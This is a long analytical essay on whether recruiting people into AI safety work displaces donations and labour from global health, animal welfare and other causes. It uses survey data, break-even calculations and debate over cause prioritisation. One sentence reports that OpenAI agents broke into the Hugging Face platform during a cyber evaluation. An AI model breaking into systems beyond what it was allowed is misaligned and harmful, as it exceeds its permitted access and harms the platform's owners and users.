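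When a trader who earns to give leaves, each person who moves up at the trading firms may do the job well, but none of them has any particular reason to replace the trader's donations. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* excludes earning to give for this reason.

### What employers say a hire is worth

The best-known dollar values for B come from a survey by Rethink Priorities, with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. The 25 respondents attended the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run organisations that support the EA movement as a whole. They imagined a typical hiring round and estimated how much money they would need to receive to be as happy to hire their second choice as their first. The average was $88,737 for a junior job and $455,278 for a senior one.

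They put a much higher value on filling the job at all. On average, they would have needed $272,222 to be indifferent about leaving a junior job empty, and $1,450,000 for a senior one. So if the first choice turned the job down, most of the hire's value would remain if the employer hired the second choice, which it might not do. The median value of hiring a second-choice junior candidate over leaving the post empty was $95,000. Rethink Priorities thought the hire might cost about that much, and suggested that hiring this person may often not be worthwhile. If so, the true B for some junior jobs is closer to the value of filling the post than to the difference in value between the first and second choices.

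The survey is a weak basis for exact figures. The respondents had 30 minutes for a long questionnaire, and several said they might have answered differently with more time. Some found the questions about hires especially hard to understand. The highest answers were typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest, and a few high ones pulled up the averages. The median answers were $50,000 for a junior job and $225,000 for a senior one. Rethink Priorities preferred averages because they better capture the total value of many hires, but warned that an average can far exceed the value of a typical hire. It also warned that the respondents may not represent EA's decision-makers, because the organisers had invited people with a particular focus on EA's branding and funding decisions.

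Two respondents commented that they had felt rushed, and one was especially cautious about the dollar values because people had come up with them in minutes. Someone pointed out in reply that respondents had been asked about the value of hires in several different ways over the years and had always given very high answers. They guessed that if those answers are misleading, the cause is more likely to be the wish to give a respectable answer than confusion. That wouldn't make the numbers any safer to use, because people who have just chosen a colleague have obvious reasons to say that the choice mattered.

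The survey also contains larger figures that would be wrong for B. Respondents valued a new member of the EA community with the lifetime potential of a typical junior hire at just over $2 million, and one with the potential of a senior hire at $7.3 million. An outreach programme could claim something like this for a newcomer who would otherwise have done little to help others, but not for someone who leaves an animal charity for AI safety, because she was already in the community and already using her potential.

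In *Earn To Give $1M/year or Work Directly?*, Yonatan Cale suggests that someone with a job offer ask the employer whether it would rather hire her, or hire its next-best candidate and receive her donations. This covers both B and the donations in one question. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Cale that he had previously donated an average of about $2 million a year but thought his work at the Centre was worth more. By that estimate, five years of his work would be worth over $10 million, more than twenty times the survey's average gap for a senior job. However, West was judging his own value, and he compared his work with his donations rather than with what the next-best candidate would have done.

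80,000 Hours gives similar advice, using the example of someone who could donate $30,000 a year. The problem with using either version to judge displacement is that the employer considers only its own gain. An AI safety organisation can say whether it would rather have an engineer or her $30,000, but if she would otherwise have given the money to a malaria charity, that charity loses it.

A commenter in *Debate* distrusted such answers, arguing that organisations have an incentive to ask for too much money because a person they turn away may donate to somebody else. The commenter preferred to assume that an organisation is indifferent between having an employee and having the money it would pay her. On that assumption, a hire is worth no more than her salary, B is close to zero, and almost any lost donation would outweigh it. But employers usually pay what they must to fill a job, which can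 be much less than the most they would pay. The assumption is more accurate for the last person an organisation decides it can afford than for a good researcher it has struggled to find.

### What people earning to give donate

The average person who earns to give doesn't resemble Sophie. In *Debate*, David Moss of Rethink Priorities reported figures from the 2020 EA Survey, then the latest to ask directly about donation amounts. Among people who said they were earning to give, the median donation was $2,000 a year, or 4.58% of income. Nearly 13% gave nothing, and only about 30% gave at least a tenth of their income.

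The top donors gave far more, with 20.7% donating $20,000 or more. Moss attributed the low median partly to the number of people new to EA. Those who joined between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of around $20,000, or about 20% of their income. Another participant suggested that some might be saving to give later. If so, a single year's donations understate what outreach could displace, especially among young people whose pay has yet to rise.

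A few very large donors could matter more than everyone else. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread, a quantitative trader in London writes that his household gave £1.5 million over ten years, just under half its income. That averages £150,000 a year, roughly as much as a hundred median donors would give. An estimate based on the median donor would greatly understate the donations lost if an outreach programme recruited him.

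### A worked example

Suppose that someone who is earning to give starts looking for work in AI safety. To get a result, the calculation needs five assumptions:

- She has a 30% chance of getting a job, so q is 0.3.
- If she gets one, she stays for five years and donates nothing in that time.
- If she fails, she misses one year of giving and then resumes it.
- The employer values her over its second choice by the survey's average amount.
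- A dollar does as much good at the AI safety organisation as at the charity she would have supported.

Nobody has measured the first three for AI safety recruits, and the last two are open to serious doubt, but they let us see which numbers matter.

For a junior job, the expected gain is 0.3 × $88,737, or $26,621. In the formula, A is five years of a recruit's giving and F is the four years she still gives if she fails. Other causes therefore lose five years of her giving with a probability of 0.3 and one year with a probability of 0.7, an average of 2.2 years. If she gives $2,000 a year, they lose $4,400, about a sixth of the gain. If she gives $20,000 a year, the loss is $44,000, more than the gain, so recruiting her for a junior job does net harm.

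The break-even donation is $26,621 divided by 2.2, or about $12,100 a year. For a senior job, the expected gain is $136,583 and the break-even donation is about $62,100 a year. Outreach could safely recruit the $20,000 donor for a senior job, but not the London trader. If his household stopped all its giving on the same pattern, the loss would be £330,000, more than twice the expected gain from a senior job even before converting pounds to dollars.

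Suppose some of a programme's recruits would otherwise have given $20,000 a year and the rest give up nothing. If recruits take junior jobs, G is $26,621 and H is $44,000, so the programme backfires when more than about 60% of them are $20,000 donors. If they take senior jobs, it couldn't backfire even if all of them were $20,000 donors. A course that reaches mostly students and people new to charitable giving is very unlikely to come near 60%. But if these donors were all like the London trader, a junior programme would backfire when they made up about 8% of recruits, or fewer after converting the currency.

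If a programme recruited only people who are earning to give, drawn at random from those in the 2020 survey, their average donation would matter rather than the median. Moss's figures put that average at $5,000 or more but set no upper limit, because they don't show how much the biggest donors gave. For the average to reach the junior break-even of $12,100, the top fifth would have to give an average of about $36,000 to $53,000 a year, depending on how much the other four-fifths gave. That is possible, since a few people can give hundreds of thousands.

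### Changing the odds and the time lost

The 30% chance of a job is a guess, but changing it affects the result less than one might expect, because recruits who are more likely to get a job add more value on average but also give up more years of donations.

| Chance of a job | Average years of giving lost | Break-even gift, junior job | Break-even gift, senior job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | $6,300 a year | $32,500 a year |
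| 30% | 2.2 | $12,100 a year | $62,100 a year |
| 50% | 3.0 | $14,800 a year | $75,900 a year |
| 100% | 5.0 | $17,700 a year | $91,100 a year |

Someone who donates $20,000 a year does net harm by moving to a junior job, even if she is certain to get it, because she would have donated $100,000 over five years and the job is worth $88,737. Someone who donates $2,000 a year does net good as long as her chance of getting a junior job is above about 2.5%. The success rate hardly matters for these two people, but it matters most for donors who give perhaps $6,000 to $17,000 a year and for people who might get a senior job but probably won't.

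The break-even donation also depends on how the recruit looks for work. If she keeps her job and keeps donating until she has an offer, other causes lose nothing if she fails, so the break-even for a junior job is $17,700 a year at any success rate. But if she quits and never resumes donating, other causes lose all five years of her donations whether or not she succeeds, and the break-even at a 30% chance of success drops to about $5,300. The median donor still gives well below that.

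The survey's respondents weren't told how long an imagined hire would stay. The junior break-even rises to about $20,500 if they assumed two years, because the recruit gives up less, and falls to about $7,200 if they assumed ten. A recruit who stays in AI safety for decades gives up far more donations than the example counts, but she also does far more work, and we can no longer learn much about her value by comparing two candidates in one hiring round.

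### Changing the value of the job

B is the least certain number in the example, and a different B can reverse the result even for the median donor. Using the survey's median of $50,000 instead of its average lowers the junior break-even to about $6,800 a year. A programme would then backfire if more than a third of its recruits were $20,000 donors. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty, the junior break-even rises to about $37,100.

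The result is much worse for a recruit who only just gets in. If her lead over the next candidate is a twentieth of the survey's average, as it is between the tenth and eleventh people in 80,000 Hours' model, her expected gain is $1,331. The break-even donation falls to about $600 a year, so recruiting even a $2,000 donor does net harm. Chains of replacement could reverse this if the candidate she kept out found other useful work. If that person added another $15,000 of value elsewhere, the expected gain would rise by $4,500, slightly more than the $4,400 that the donor's usual charities would lose.

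AI safety employers may not resemble the survey's respondents, who mostly worked on supporting the EA movement. An organisation with a few senior researchers may care more about getting the right person, since 80,000 Hours expected ability to vary most in research. A fellowship or fast-growing team that takes many people may have many nearly equal candidates around its cut-off. Rethink Priorities also put the questions to a wider set of EA organisations and saw no sign that they valued hires less, but only five answered. A survey that asked AI safety employers about the last person hired, as well as the first choice, would improve this calculation more than a better estimate of q.

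### Recruits who leave other direct work

The loss can be larger for people who leave other direct work than for the median donor. Suppose a junior manager at a health charity is worth $88,737 more than her successor over five years, the same advantage she would have in a junior AI safety job. She quits to look for such a job. As before, she has a 30% chance of finding one, and if she fails, she returns to equally useful health work after a year.

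Her expected gain for AI safety is again $26,621. Health work has a 0.3 probability of losing all five years of her lead and a 0.7 probability of losing one year, for an expected loss of $39,044. Charities can replace her much more easily than they can replace a gift, but they still lose almost nine times what they lose when a $2,000 donor makes the same attempt. Most donors in the survey gave so little that charities lose less when those donors are drawn away than when a capable manager is.

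Her switch does net good only if the AI safety job is worth at least about one and a half times as much as the health job. If she can't get back into health work, it has to be worth more than three times as much. If she waits for an offer before quitting, it only has to be worth more than the health job. Advisers could therefore prevent much of the displacement, without turning anyone away from AI safety, by suggesting that people in useful jobs apply before they resign.

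All these comparisons assume that a dollar, or a dollar's worth of work, does equal good in both causes. If a dollar to the charity that loses a donor does three times as much good as a dollar to the AI safety employer, the junior break-even drops from $12,100 a year to about $4,000. If it does a third as much, the break-even rises to about $36,300. People's estimates of the value of AI safety often differ by much more than a factor of three, so two people could accept every other number and still reach opposite answers about the same recruit.

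## How the answer depends on the value placed on AI safety and other causes

On the assumptions above, if the health manager's old job and an AI safety job do equal good, quitting to look for the AI safety job is a loss of about $12,400. If the AI safety job does ten times as much good, quitting is a gain of about $227,000. If it does half as much, quitting is a loss of about $25,700. Her odds of finding an AI safety job, her successor and her old employer are the same in all three cases.

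### The case for putting AI first

The boldest case for AI safety starts from longtermism. Longtermists should want humanity to survive and whatever they value to start growing early, because small gains compound. Advanced AI could determine both, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, while one that shared human goals could bring abundance much sooner. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, about three times his figure for pandemics and a hundred times his figure for nuclear war.

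Supporters of this view accept that each extra person achieves less as the field grows, but they think AI safety starts so far ahead of other causes that it would still lead after most longtermists had joined. The strongest version would have at least 95% of longtermists working on it. This figure includes project managers, novelists, politicians and people who make a lot of money to fund the field, so it is less drastic than it sounds. A malaria charity could still lose money if a trader who already earns to give kept her job but redirected her donations to AI safety.

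A specialist in nuclear weapons might still do more good by staying in that field, because a nuclear war could destroy humanity before it builds safe AI. Supporters of AI safety outreach reply that neither nuclear war nor a pandemic is likely to kill everyone. But the survivors might never rebuild. If a collapse had a 10% chance of being permanent, a longtermist could treat it as a tenth as bad as extinction. That is a large discount, but a specialist's twenty years of experience might still outweigh it.

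Much of AI safety's lead over other causes comes from counting future people. Suppose a donor cares only about the next 120 years, in which humanity might live about a trillion years of healthy life. If $1 billion of work on catastrophic risks lowers the chance of losing those years by 0.03 percentage points, it saves an expected 300 healthy years per $1,000, far more than global health work that saves 22. If it lowers the chance by only 0.0025 points, it saves 25 years per $1,000, which is almost level with global health. No experiment can show which estimate is right.

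An undergraduate choosing between AI safety research and founding a company to fund charities compared the two using deliberately cautious numbers, including a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe. By this estimate, the founder would have to give global health charities about $5 million a year to match the research career. But the estimate also assumed that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%, which nobody has measured, and it counted about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. If it counted only the 8 billion people alive today, the required donation would fall to roughly $500,000 a year, which a successful founder could afford.

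### Whether AI makes other work useless

Some people go further and argue that AI will make work on other causes almost worthless. A successful recruit adds more if AI safety is more important than people thought, whereas this argument reduces the loss to the cause she leaves. If other work is worth nothing, that loss is zero, and displacement could never make outreach backfire.

The hope that superintelligent AI will cure malaria and end factory farming isn't a good reason to stop working on them now, because even if AI solves these problems in five years, people and animals benefit from the work done in the meantime. A malaria net lasts about three years, so its value hardly depends on what AI does in ten years. New technology also isn't enough by itself. Very good treatments for HIV already exist, but political changes in the United States have cut the support that delivers them. By one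 estimate, the cuts will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

Factory farming may be harder for AI to solve than malaria. AI could design cheap cultured meat, but people might refuse to eat it, legislators might ban it, and meat companies would have AI too. An AI that follows most people's present preferences might make factory farms more efficient. Nobody will use AI to defend malaria, except perhaps to design a weapon. Sceptics of a quick solution also argued at first that cultured meat factories would take years to build. They dropped that argument when a commenter replied that rich investors could build many at once, perhaps within a couple of years, and relied instead on the social and legal barriers.

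Even if AI will probably kill everyone, other causes still matter unless that outcome is close to certain. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should still expect health and animal work to matter in the other 90% of cases. Rethink Priorities uses this reasoning in its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in 2026, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. If a worldview in its model includes a 10% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, the model takes 10% off the value of everything except work on AI risk. A 10% discount barely changes how much a charity loses when a good manager leaves.

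Others think AI will change the world so unpredictably that people should save their money and wait. But if the changes are as likely to help a plan as to hurt it, the plan may still be the best available. When work on a cause pauses, its experts also leave and may not come back. The same uncertainty applies to AI safety, since researchers are studying systems and laws that may soon be out of date.

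These replies refute the claim that other work is useless, but not the more moderate claim that AI might remove 50–90% of the expected value of some projects. If the health manager's old job lost 70% of its value, an AI safety job would have to be worth only 0.44 times the health job's original estimated value, instead of nearly 1.5 times. Some work gains value instead. For example, restricting the ingredients of biological weapons matters more if AI supplies the knowledge that would-be attackers now lack. Defenders of AI safety doubt that there are many such cases, because a plan made without considering AI will rarely prove more valuable once AI is considered.

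### When uncertainty is a reason to spread effort

People unsure which cause is best might want to support several. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why the large funder he co-founded, now called Coefficient Giving, did so. He guessed that in fields such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good.

Suppose a funder has ten equal grants to make and ten causes to choose from. One grant does 5 units of good in the best cause and 1 unit in each of the others. Suppose also that ten grants to the best cause do only twice as much good as one, or 10 units. One grant to each cause does 5 + 9, or 14 units. With returns diminishing at that rate, putting everything into the best cause beats an even split only if one grant there does more than nine times as much good as one grant to any of the others.

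People can therefore accept that returns diminish and still disagree about spreading resources across causes. Someone who thinks AI safety is a thousand times better than other causes will put everything into it, and Karnofsky conceded that a difference of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. He also didn't recommend spreading for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. A nurse planning her career is in much the same position, because her own move is too small to change the returns in either field. She should therefore go where one more person with her skills does the most good.

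A funder or adviser who influences thousands of careers can change those returns. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year would probably fund the best opportunities in a field like AI risk over the next decade or so, and that much larger sums would do far less good per dollar. Bergal's team at the same funder passed $150 million in 2025. The field can use more money now than in 2016, so the team may not have reached the point where returns fall sharply. But Karnofsky's guess, made when the field was tiny, doesn't justify assuming that the next thousand recruits will be as valuable as the first thousand.

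Uncertainty is a weaker reason to split donations between causes if returns don't diminish. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* considers a donor who doesn't know which of two causes is better, but expects her last dollar to either cause to do as much good as her first. If she wants to do the most good on average, she should give everything to the cause with the higher expected value, however unsure she is. If she wants to limit how much good she could lose by choosing wrongly, she should split her money. When neither cause can do harm, this second rule gives each a share in proportion to the most good it could possibly do per dollar. She would have to guess that maximum for AI safety, since nobody knows it.

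The post also simulated a donor who dislikes risk. Dividing money in proportion to her best guess about each cause was rarely the ideal choice but never extremely wrong. People disagree about whether charitable donors should dislike risk in this way. A commenter imagined a choice between a 60% chance of helping two people, with a 40% chance of helping neither, and the certainty of helping one of them, chosen by a coin toss. A cautious donor may prefer the certainty, even though the gamble gives each person a 60% chance of being helped instead of 50%. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* favors the gamble and recommends funding the cause with the highest expected value until its returns diminish.

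Rethink Priorities nonetheless opposes putting everything into one cause, because it thinks this would take more confidence about moral weights, attitudes to risk and the effects of our actions than anyone can justify. That is a good argument against telling everyone to leave global health, but it doesn't show that too many people have already left. Whether too many have left depends on how many people work in each field and what one more would add.

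### Widening the set of AI problems

Some of the conflict disappears if people can work on the effects of AI within their existing field. An animal advocate could try to get more material on animal suffering into AI training data, or campaign against farming technologies that AI would make cheaper and crueller. A pandemic specialist could prepare for pathogens that someone designs with AI. Others could work on protecting democratic government or sharing the wealth that AI creates.

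This approach reduces displacement because people keep the skills and contacts that made them useful. The animal advocate doesn't have to spend a year applying for jobs, and she may be better at this work than at studying how models behave. If the work affects how the arrival of AGI turns out, it provides some of the benefit of recruiting her while taking little away from her old cause.

People who try to adapt their work to AGI may just relabel what they already do. Someone who has worked on climate change for ten years can usually think of a way in which that work makes the world calmer, and so better able to handle AI. But the best work in a world with AGI coming soon is unlikely to be the same as the best work in a world without it. They should compare their new project with the best one they could do anywhere, not just check that AI hasn't made their old one pointless. Adapting existing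 work also does less for programmes such as malaria net distribution, which have little to do with how AGI arrives and will still lose staff and donors to AI safety.

### How much one more safety worker adds

The case for recruiting also depends on how much the next person in AI safety would achieve, which could be much less than the average. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* thought that cutting the number of people from 1,000 to 500 would reduce the chance of averting disaster by much less than half. If so, dividing the field's total achievement by its headcount overestimates what a new recruit adds.

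Other critics think that AI companies would do much of the safety research anyway. Safer models protect a company's brand and help it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so it will pay for safety research until another dollar would earn at least as much if spent on making models more powerful. If outsiders supply the same research free, the company can spend less on it and put the savings into capabilities. A recruit could then add almost nothing even if nobody else had applied for her job, and comparing her with the runner-up would miss this.

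Public alarm may have a similar effect. Visible failures push companies and governments to try harder, and fewer failures let them relax. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. People who make this argument think the incident gave companies much stronger reasons to invest in safety, and that a researcher who prevents the next small failure may also prevent the regulation that would have followed. *Notes on risk compensation* describes how an AI company might respond to safety work by building something more capable than it would otherwise have risked. This can cancel some or all of the safety benefit, and in some versions of the paper's model it leaves the world less safe.

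These arguments apply best to research that companies can sell, such as training current models not to take harmful actions. They apply much less to policy advocacy, methods for verifying an international treaty, or ambitious research that would only help with later systems. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical research might not happen otherwise, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual impact. Even work that companies would fund may be better if the people doing it worry about catastrophe and not just about passing a test. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* thought that the core problems probably need people who focus on them, and that research done for other purposes would help little.

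A recruit's field within AI safety could therefore matter as much as the choice between AI safety and global health. Almost any loss to her old cause outweighs the gain if she joins a team doing work its company would have paid for anyway, but the same loss could be small compared with the gain if she works on a treaty that few others are studying.

Most safety research may also fail, but that is less worrying than a few projects doing harm, for example by making powerful AI easier to sell. Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 960 achieve nothing, 28 help and 12 do harm. If the harms are the same size as the benefits, the projects together do as much good as 16 successes, which might still be worth a great deal. But if the average harm is more than about 2.3 times the average benefit, the projects do more harm than good. Recruiting people for them would then backfire even if none of the recruits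 had given anything up.

### What timelines change

Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans…*, that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave about a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involved by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap arises because Clark was forecasting a different event from the institute's AGI, which has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

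A student who starts a five-year doctorate in late 2026 will finish in 2031, three years after the later of Clark's dates but almost two decades before the experts' median. If the fast forecast is right, outreach should look for people who can contribute within a year or two, such as managers, policy staff and experienced engineers. These are often the people whose loss this year would hurt other causes most.

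Short timelines can also reduce what other causes lose when a donor switches to AI safety, but only if AGI would have ended her income or the need for her donations. Someone who would have given $20,000 a year to poverty charities for 30 years deprives them of $600,000 by stopping. If AGI would have ended her job or solved poverty after five years, they lose only $100,000. If she could have kept earning after AGI arrived and poverty continued, they still lose $600,000.

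If the danger from AI is far off, a student has time to train properly, and a poor first choice does less harm because she can change direction. But the cause she would otherwise have worked on could lose decades of her work. A trader could also give to charity now and move into AI safety when the danger is closer, though by then she might no longer want to.

### How much better AI safety work has to be

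The earlier formula gives a rough exchange rate between causes. Suppose that someone in a useful job quits and spends a year training and applying. At the end of it she either starts work in AI safety or returns to equally useful work in her old cause. Let q be her chance of getting the job, and T the number of years that count, including the year of training. Let r be the good she does in a year of AI safety work, divided by the good she does in a year of her old job, after allowing for replacements in both. She gives up T years of her old work and gets back T − 1 years of one kind or the other, so the switch pays if:

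r > 1 + 1 / (q(T − 1))

| Chance of getting a job | 2 years count | 5 years count | 20 years count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

With a 30% chance of success and five years, a year of AI safety work has to do 1.8 times as much good as a year of her old work. The figure for the health manager was only about 1.5, because successful recruits in that example started their new jobs at once. If she can't return to her old field after failing, the required ratio at a 30% chance rises to 6.7 with two years, 4.2 with five and 3.5 with twenty.

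For someone who thinks AI safety work is a hundred times as valuable as the work recruits would otherwise do, every cell of the table shows a gain. Displacement then hardly matters, and outreach could backfire only if recruits did harm or added almost nothing. Someone who puts the ratio at 2 should discourage a recruit with a 30% chance of getting a job in AI safety if only two years count, but encourage her if five do. Someone who puts it below 1 should discourage even a recruit who is guaranteed a job.

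The ratio also differs from person to person, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that the average AI safety worker does ten times as much good as the average health worker, and that a manager is five times as good as average in health but would be only half as good as average in AI safety. She would do the same amount of good in either job. Since she would lose a year by switching, she should stay in health, even though she and the recruiter may both rank AI safety far above health.

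## What surveys show about where people move

The health manager is a made-up example, and the scale of displacement depends on how many real people are in her position. The best evidence comes from the EA Survey, which volunteers started in 2014 and Rethink Priorities now runs every year or two. Nobody has a full list of EA members, so nobody knows how well the respondents represent them. The survey also misses recruits who came to AI safety without going through EA. Those recruits probably had less to give up, so displacement should be easier to find among respondents than among recruits in general.

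### People who changed cause

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked people whether the cause they put first had changed since they got involved in EA. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% said it had. Most of them (784 people) also described their earlier cause, and 57% of those descriptions were of global poverty, followed by climate change at 11%. About 54% of the people who had changed now favoured work on the long-term future and catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI.

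These two percentages don't show how many people went from poverty to AI. The team never asked what people had switched to, but inferred it from another question, in which everyone had to choose one of five broad categories. From the percentages alone, the share of switchers who went from poverty to the long-term category could be anywhere from about a tenth to about a half. The long-term category was the most common destination for people who had started with poverty, but some of them may have had risks other than AI in mind. Even among respondents who rated climate change a top priority, 46% picked the long-term category when they could choose only one.

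The team also looked at 572 people who had changed cause, described their old one, and given exactly one specific cause the top rating. Among those who had started with poverty or animal welfare, AI was the most common choice, but far from a majority chose it, and the rest had moved to many different causes. Few people had moved towards poverty, since 84% of those who chose it in the five-way question had never changed cause. Of those who chose the long-term category, 55% had changed cause.

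Many EA members came to care more about AI and less about poverty. But a change of priorities is displacement only if it changes what someone does. A student who put poverty first in 2015 and AI first in 2019 may never have given anything to a malaria charity, and a doctor can decide that AI matters most and still stay at her clinic. The survey team also didn't ask why people had changed their priorities. EA groups spend much of their time comparing causes, so some members would have moved towards AI even without outreach aimed at recruiting them.

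People may also misremember what they used to think. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, avoided this problem by matching 184 people who had filled in the survey in both 2015 and 2017. The percentages they published correspond to these numbers of people:

| Change from 2015 to 2017 | AI | Global poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Began to rate it top or near the top | 36 | 9 |
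| Stopped rating it top or near the top | 7 | 17 |
| Began to rate it top | 24 | 11 |
| Stopped rating it top | 13 | 35 |

On the looser measure in the first two rows, AI gained a net 29 people and poverty lost a net of only eight. Only 17 people dropped poverty from their top group, so at least 19 of the 36 who added AI to theirs did not drop poverty. Animal welfare also gained supporters, and politics lost the most. On the stricter measure, poverty lost a net 24 people and AI gained a net 11. Many members evidently still thought poverty very important but no longer put it first. That change could matter a lot for someone who gives everything to her favourite cause, but not at all for someone who splits her donations.

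This is the best evidence that individual members changed their minds, but it is small and old. It ends eight years before 80,000 Hours turned most of its effort to AI, and it leaves out anyone who lost interest in EA between the two surveys. Rethink Priorities can match the answers of some people who responded in both 2022 and 2024, so it could repeat the comparison for more recent years. The published results on causes compare the average answers of all respondents in each year, and those averages can change even if no one changes their mind.

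### Whether engagement changes minds or selects people

By 2024, AI had caught up with global health, which had been well ahead in 2015. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, by Ballan, reports that about 70% of roughly 1,850 respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. Animal welfare had also joined the leading group. AI and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings had risen steadily since the survey first included them.

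Ratings for animal welfare and AI rose at the same time, which suggests that AI doesn't draw support from every other cause. Climate change and mental health did fall to their lowest ratings yet. But respondents can rate two causes more highly at once, even though they can't give the same week of work or the same donation to both. An animal charity could therefore lose staff to AI safety in a year when its cause became more popular.

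Highly engaged members favour AI much more than others do. When respondents to the 2024 survey said how EA should divide its resources, the highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term, while the less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The 2022 survey found a similar split. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, compared the number of people who gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes with the number who gave it only to causes such as global poverty and mental health. The first group was much larger among the highly engaged (47% against 13%) but slightly smaller among the less engaged (26% against 31%).

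One explanation is that people who spend time in EA hear the arguments for AI safety and come to accept them. Another is that people who already favour AI get more involved, while people who favour other causes leave. Suppose a group has 50 members who favour global health and 50 who favour AI. If 20 of the global health supporters leave, the share favouring AI rises from 50% to 62.5%, though nobody has changed their mind.

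Hurford and Barnett's matched respondents show that some people change their minds, but there is also evidence of selection. In 2019, differing views on causes were the second most common reason people gave for their interest in EA declining over the past year. *EA Survey 2018 Series How long do EAs stay in EA* puts the share of members who stay at about 60%, a guess based on sources that pointed to figures from 16% to 74%. If 40% leave, and health supporters leave more often than others, the survey could show a strong trend towards AI even if few people changed their minds.

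The way the survey measures engagement may exaggerate the difference. One reader of Jamie E and Moss objected that the scale gives credit for working at EA organisations but little for earning to give or for a career elsewhere. A committed donor who funds malaria nets would then count as less engaged. David Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment or impact, but replied that other measures show the same pattern. In the survey sample, even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, usually a promise to donate a tenth of one's income, leaned more towards longtermist causes than people who hadn't.

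A shift toward more engaged respondents can't explain all of the rise in AI's average rating. The share of highly engaged respondents grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which alone would have raised the average. But AI's rating also rose within both the more and the less engaged groups. It's unclear whether people in each group changed their minds or AI supporters replaced those who left.

The two explanations imply different losses. If a donor becomes convinced about AI and redirects her giving, the charities she used to support lose money. A donor who leaves EA because she is tired of hearing about AI may keep giving the same charities as much as before, or she may give less once she has no friends who donate. The EA Survey would not include a donor who has left, whether or not her giving fell.

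Another reader pointed out that most of the money for EA movement building goes to longtermist groups, and was impressed that global health did so well despite this. Moss was unsure how much the money mattered. He guessed that a lot of the pressure towards longtermist causes comes from the support of influential people in EA, which is partly separate from funding. If he is right, a funder who cut its budget for AI safety outreach would reduce displacement by less than it might expect, because members would still see influential people supporting longtermist causes.

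### People who might not have joined

Other causes could also lose people who never join EA but would have found those causes through it. Rethink Priorities looked into this in a supplementary survey that about 600 people answered between December 2023 and January 2024. Respondents were asked whether they would still have got involved in EA if it had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Jamie E and Moss report that 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have and 31.5% thought they more likely wouldn't have, leaving about 11% in between.

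The 31.5% figure covers people drawn to EA by every cause, including AI, and the published results don't separate them, so EA would not necessarily lose that share of newcomers if it promoted only AI. Someone who came for AI and says she wouldn't have joined without it would have been happy with a movement devoted to AI. Respondents also had to imagine that EA did almost nothing on their cause, which is a more drastic change than making the cause less prominent on the home page.

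The figure could also be too low. Everyone who answered had joined EA, so it leaves out people already put off by the attention to AI. Respondents may also overestimate how open-minded they were at the start. Most said that EA's general ideas had mattered more to them than its specific causes, but they answered after spending time in a movement whose members take pride in its ideas.

Even an accurate count of missing recruits wouldn't measure the work or donations lost. A nurse who leaves an EA website because it is all about AI may go on nursing and giving to a health charity, as she would have if she had never seen it. Her cause then loses only the extra work and donations she would have contributed as an EA member. The supplement had no question about what people would have done if they hadn't joined.

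### The share earning to give

The share of EA Survey respondents who named earning to give as their main strategy for doing good through their career rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15% in 2024, when it was the second most common strategy after research, at 18.5%. If AI safety outreach were drawing large numbers of EA members away from earning to give, that share should have fallen as outreach grew.

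This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which a growing field steadily turns donors into researchers. But the two samples differ a good deal in size. *FTX community response survey results*, a report on how EA members reacted to the collapse of a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded the movement, gives 3,567 as the number of people who completed the 2022 survey. Only 2,078 took part in 2024. If the percentages applied to everyone in each sample, about 364 people were earning to give in 2022 and about 312 in 2024. The higher share therefore doesn't prove that EA gained donors, though the people missing from the 2024 sample may still be earning to give and have just stopped filling in surveys.

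The 2024 respondents were also older, with an average age of 32.4 compared with 30.6, and fewer of them were students. The share still deciding on a strategy fell from 19.6% to 14%. Someone who graduates and takes a well-paid job may move from "still deciding" to earning to give, whatever AI safety groups are doing. But this doesn't explain the whole increase in earning to give, because the share also rose among people who had decided, from 12.7% to 17.4%.

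A change in how engaged respondents were doesn't seem to explain the rise in earning to give either. Among less engaged respondents, 21.4% were earning to give, compared with 9.8% of highly engaged ones, so a less engaged sample would have a larger share of people earning to give. But the 2024 percentages imply that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged, the same as in 2022.

The difference between 21.4% and 9.8% again raises the problem of cause and effect. Perhaps donors become researchers and managers as they get more involved, which would be displacement if they had been giving to other causes. Or people who wanted to stay in a good software job may never have needed to attend many conferences. The survey also counts working for an EA organisation as a sign of high engagement, which guarantees some of the difference.

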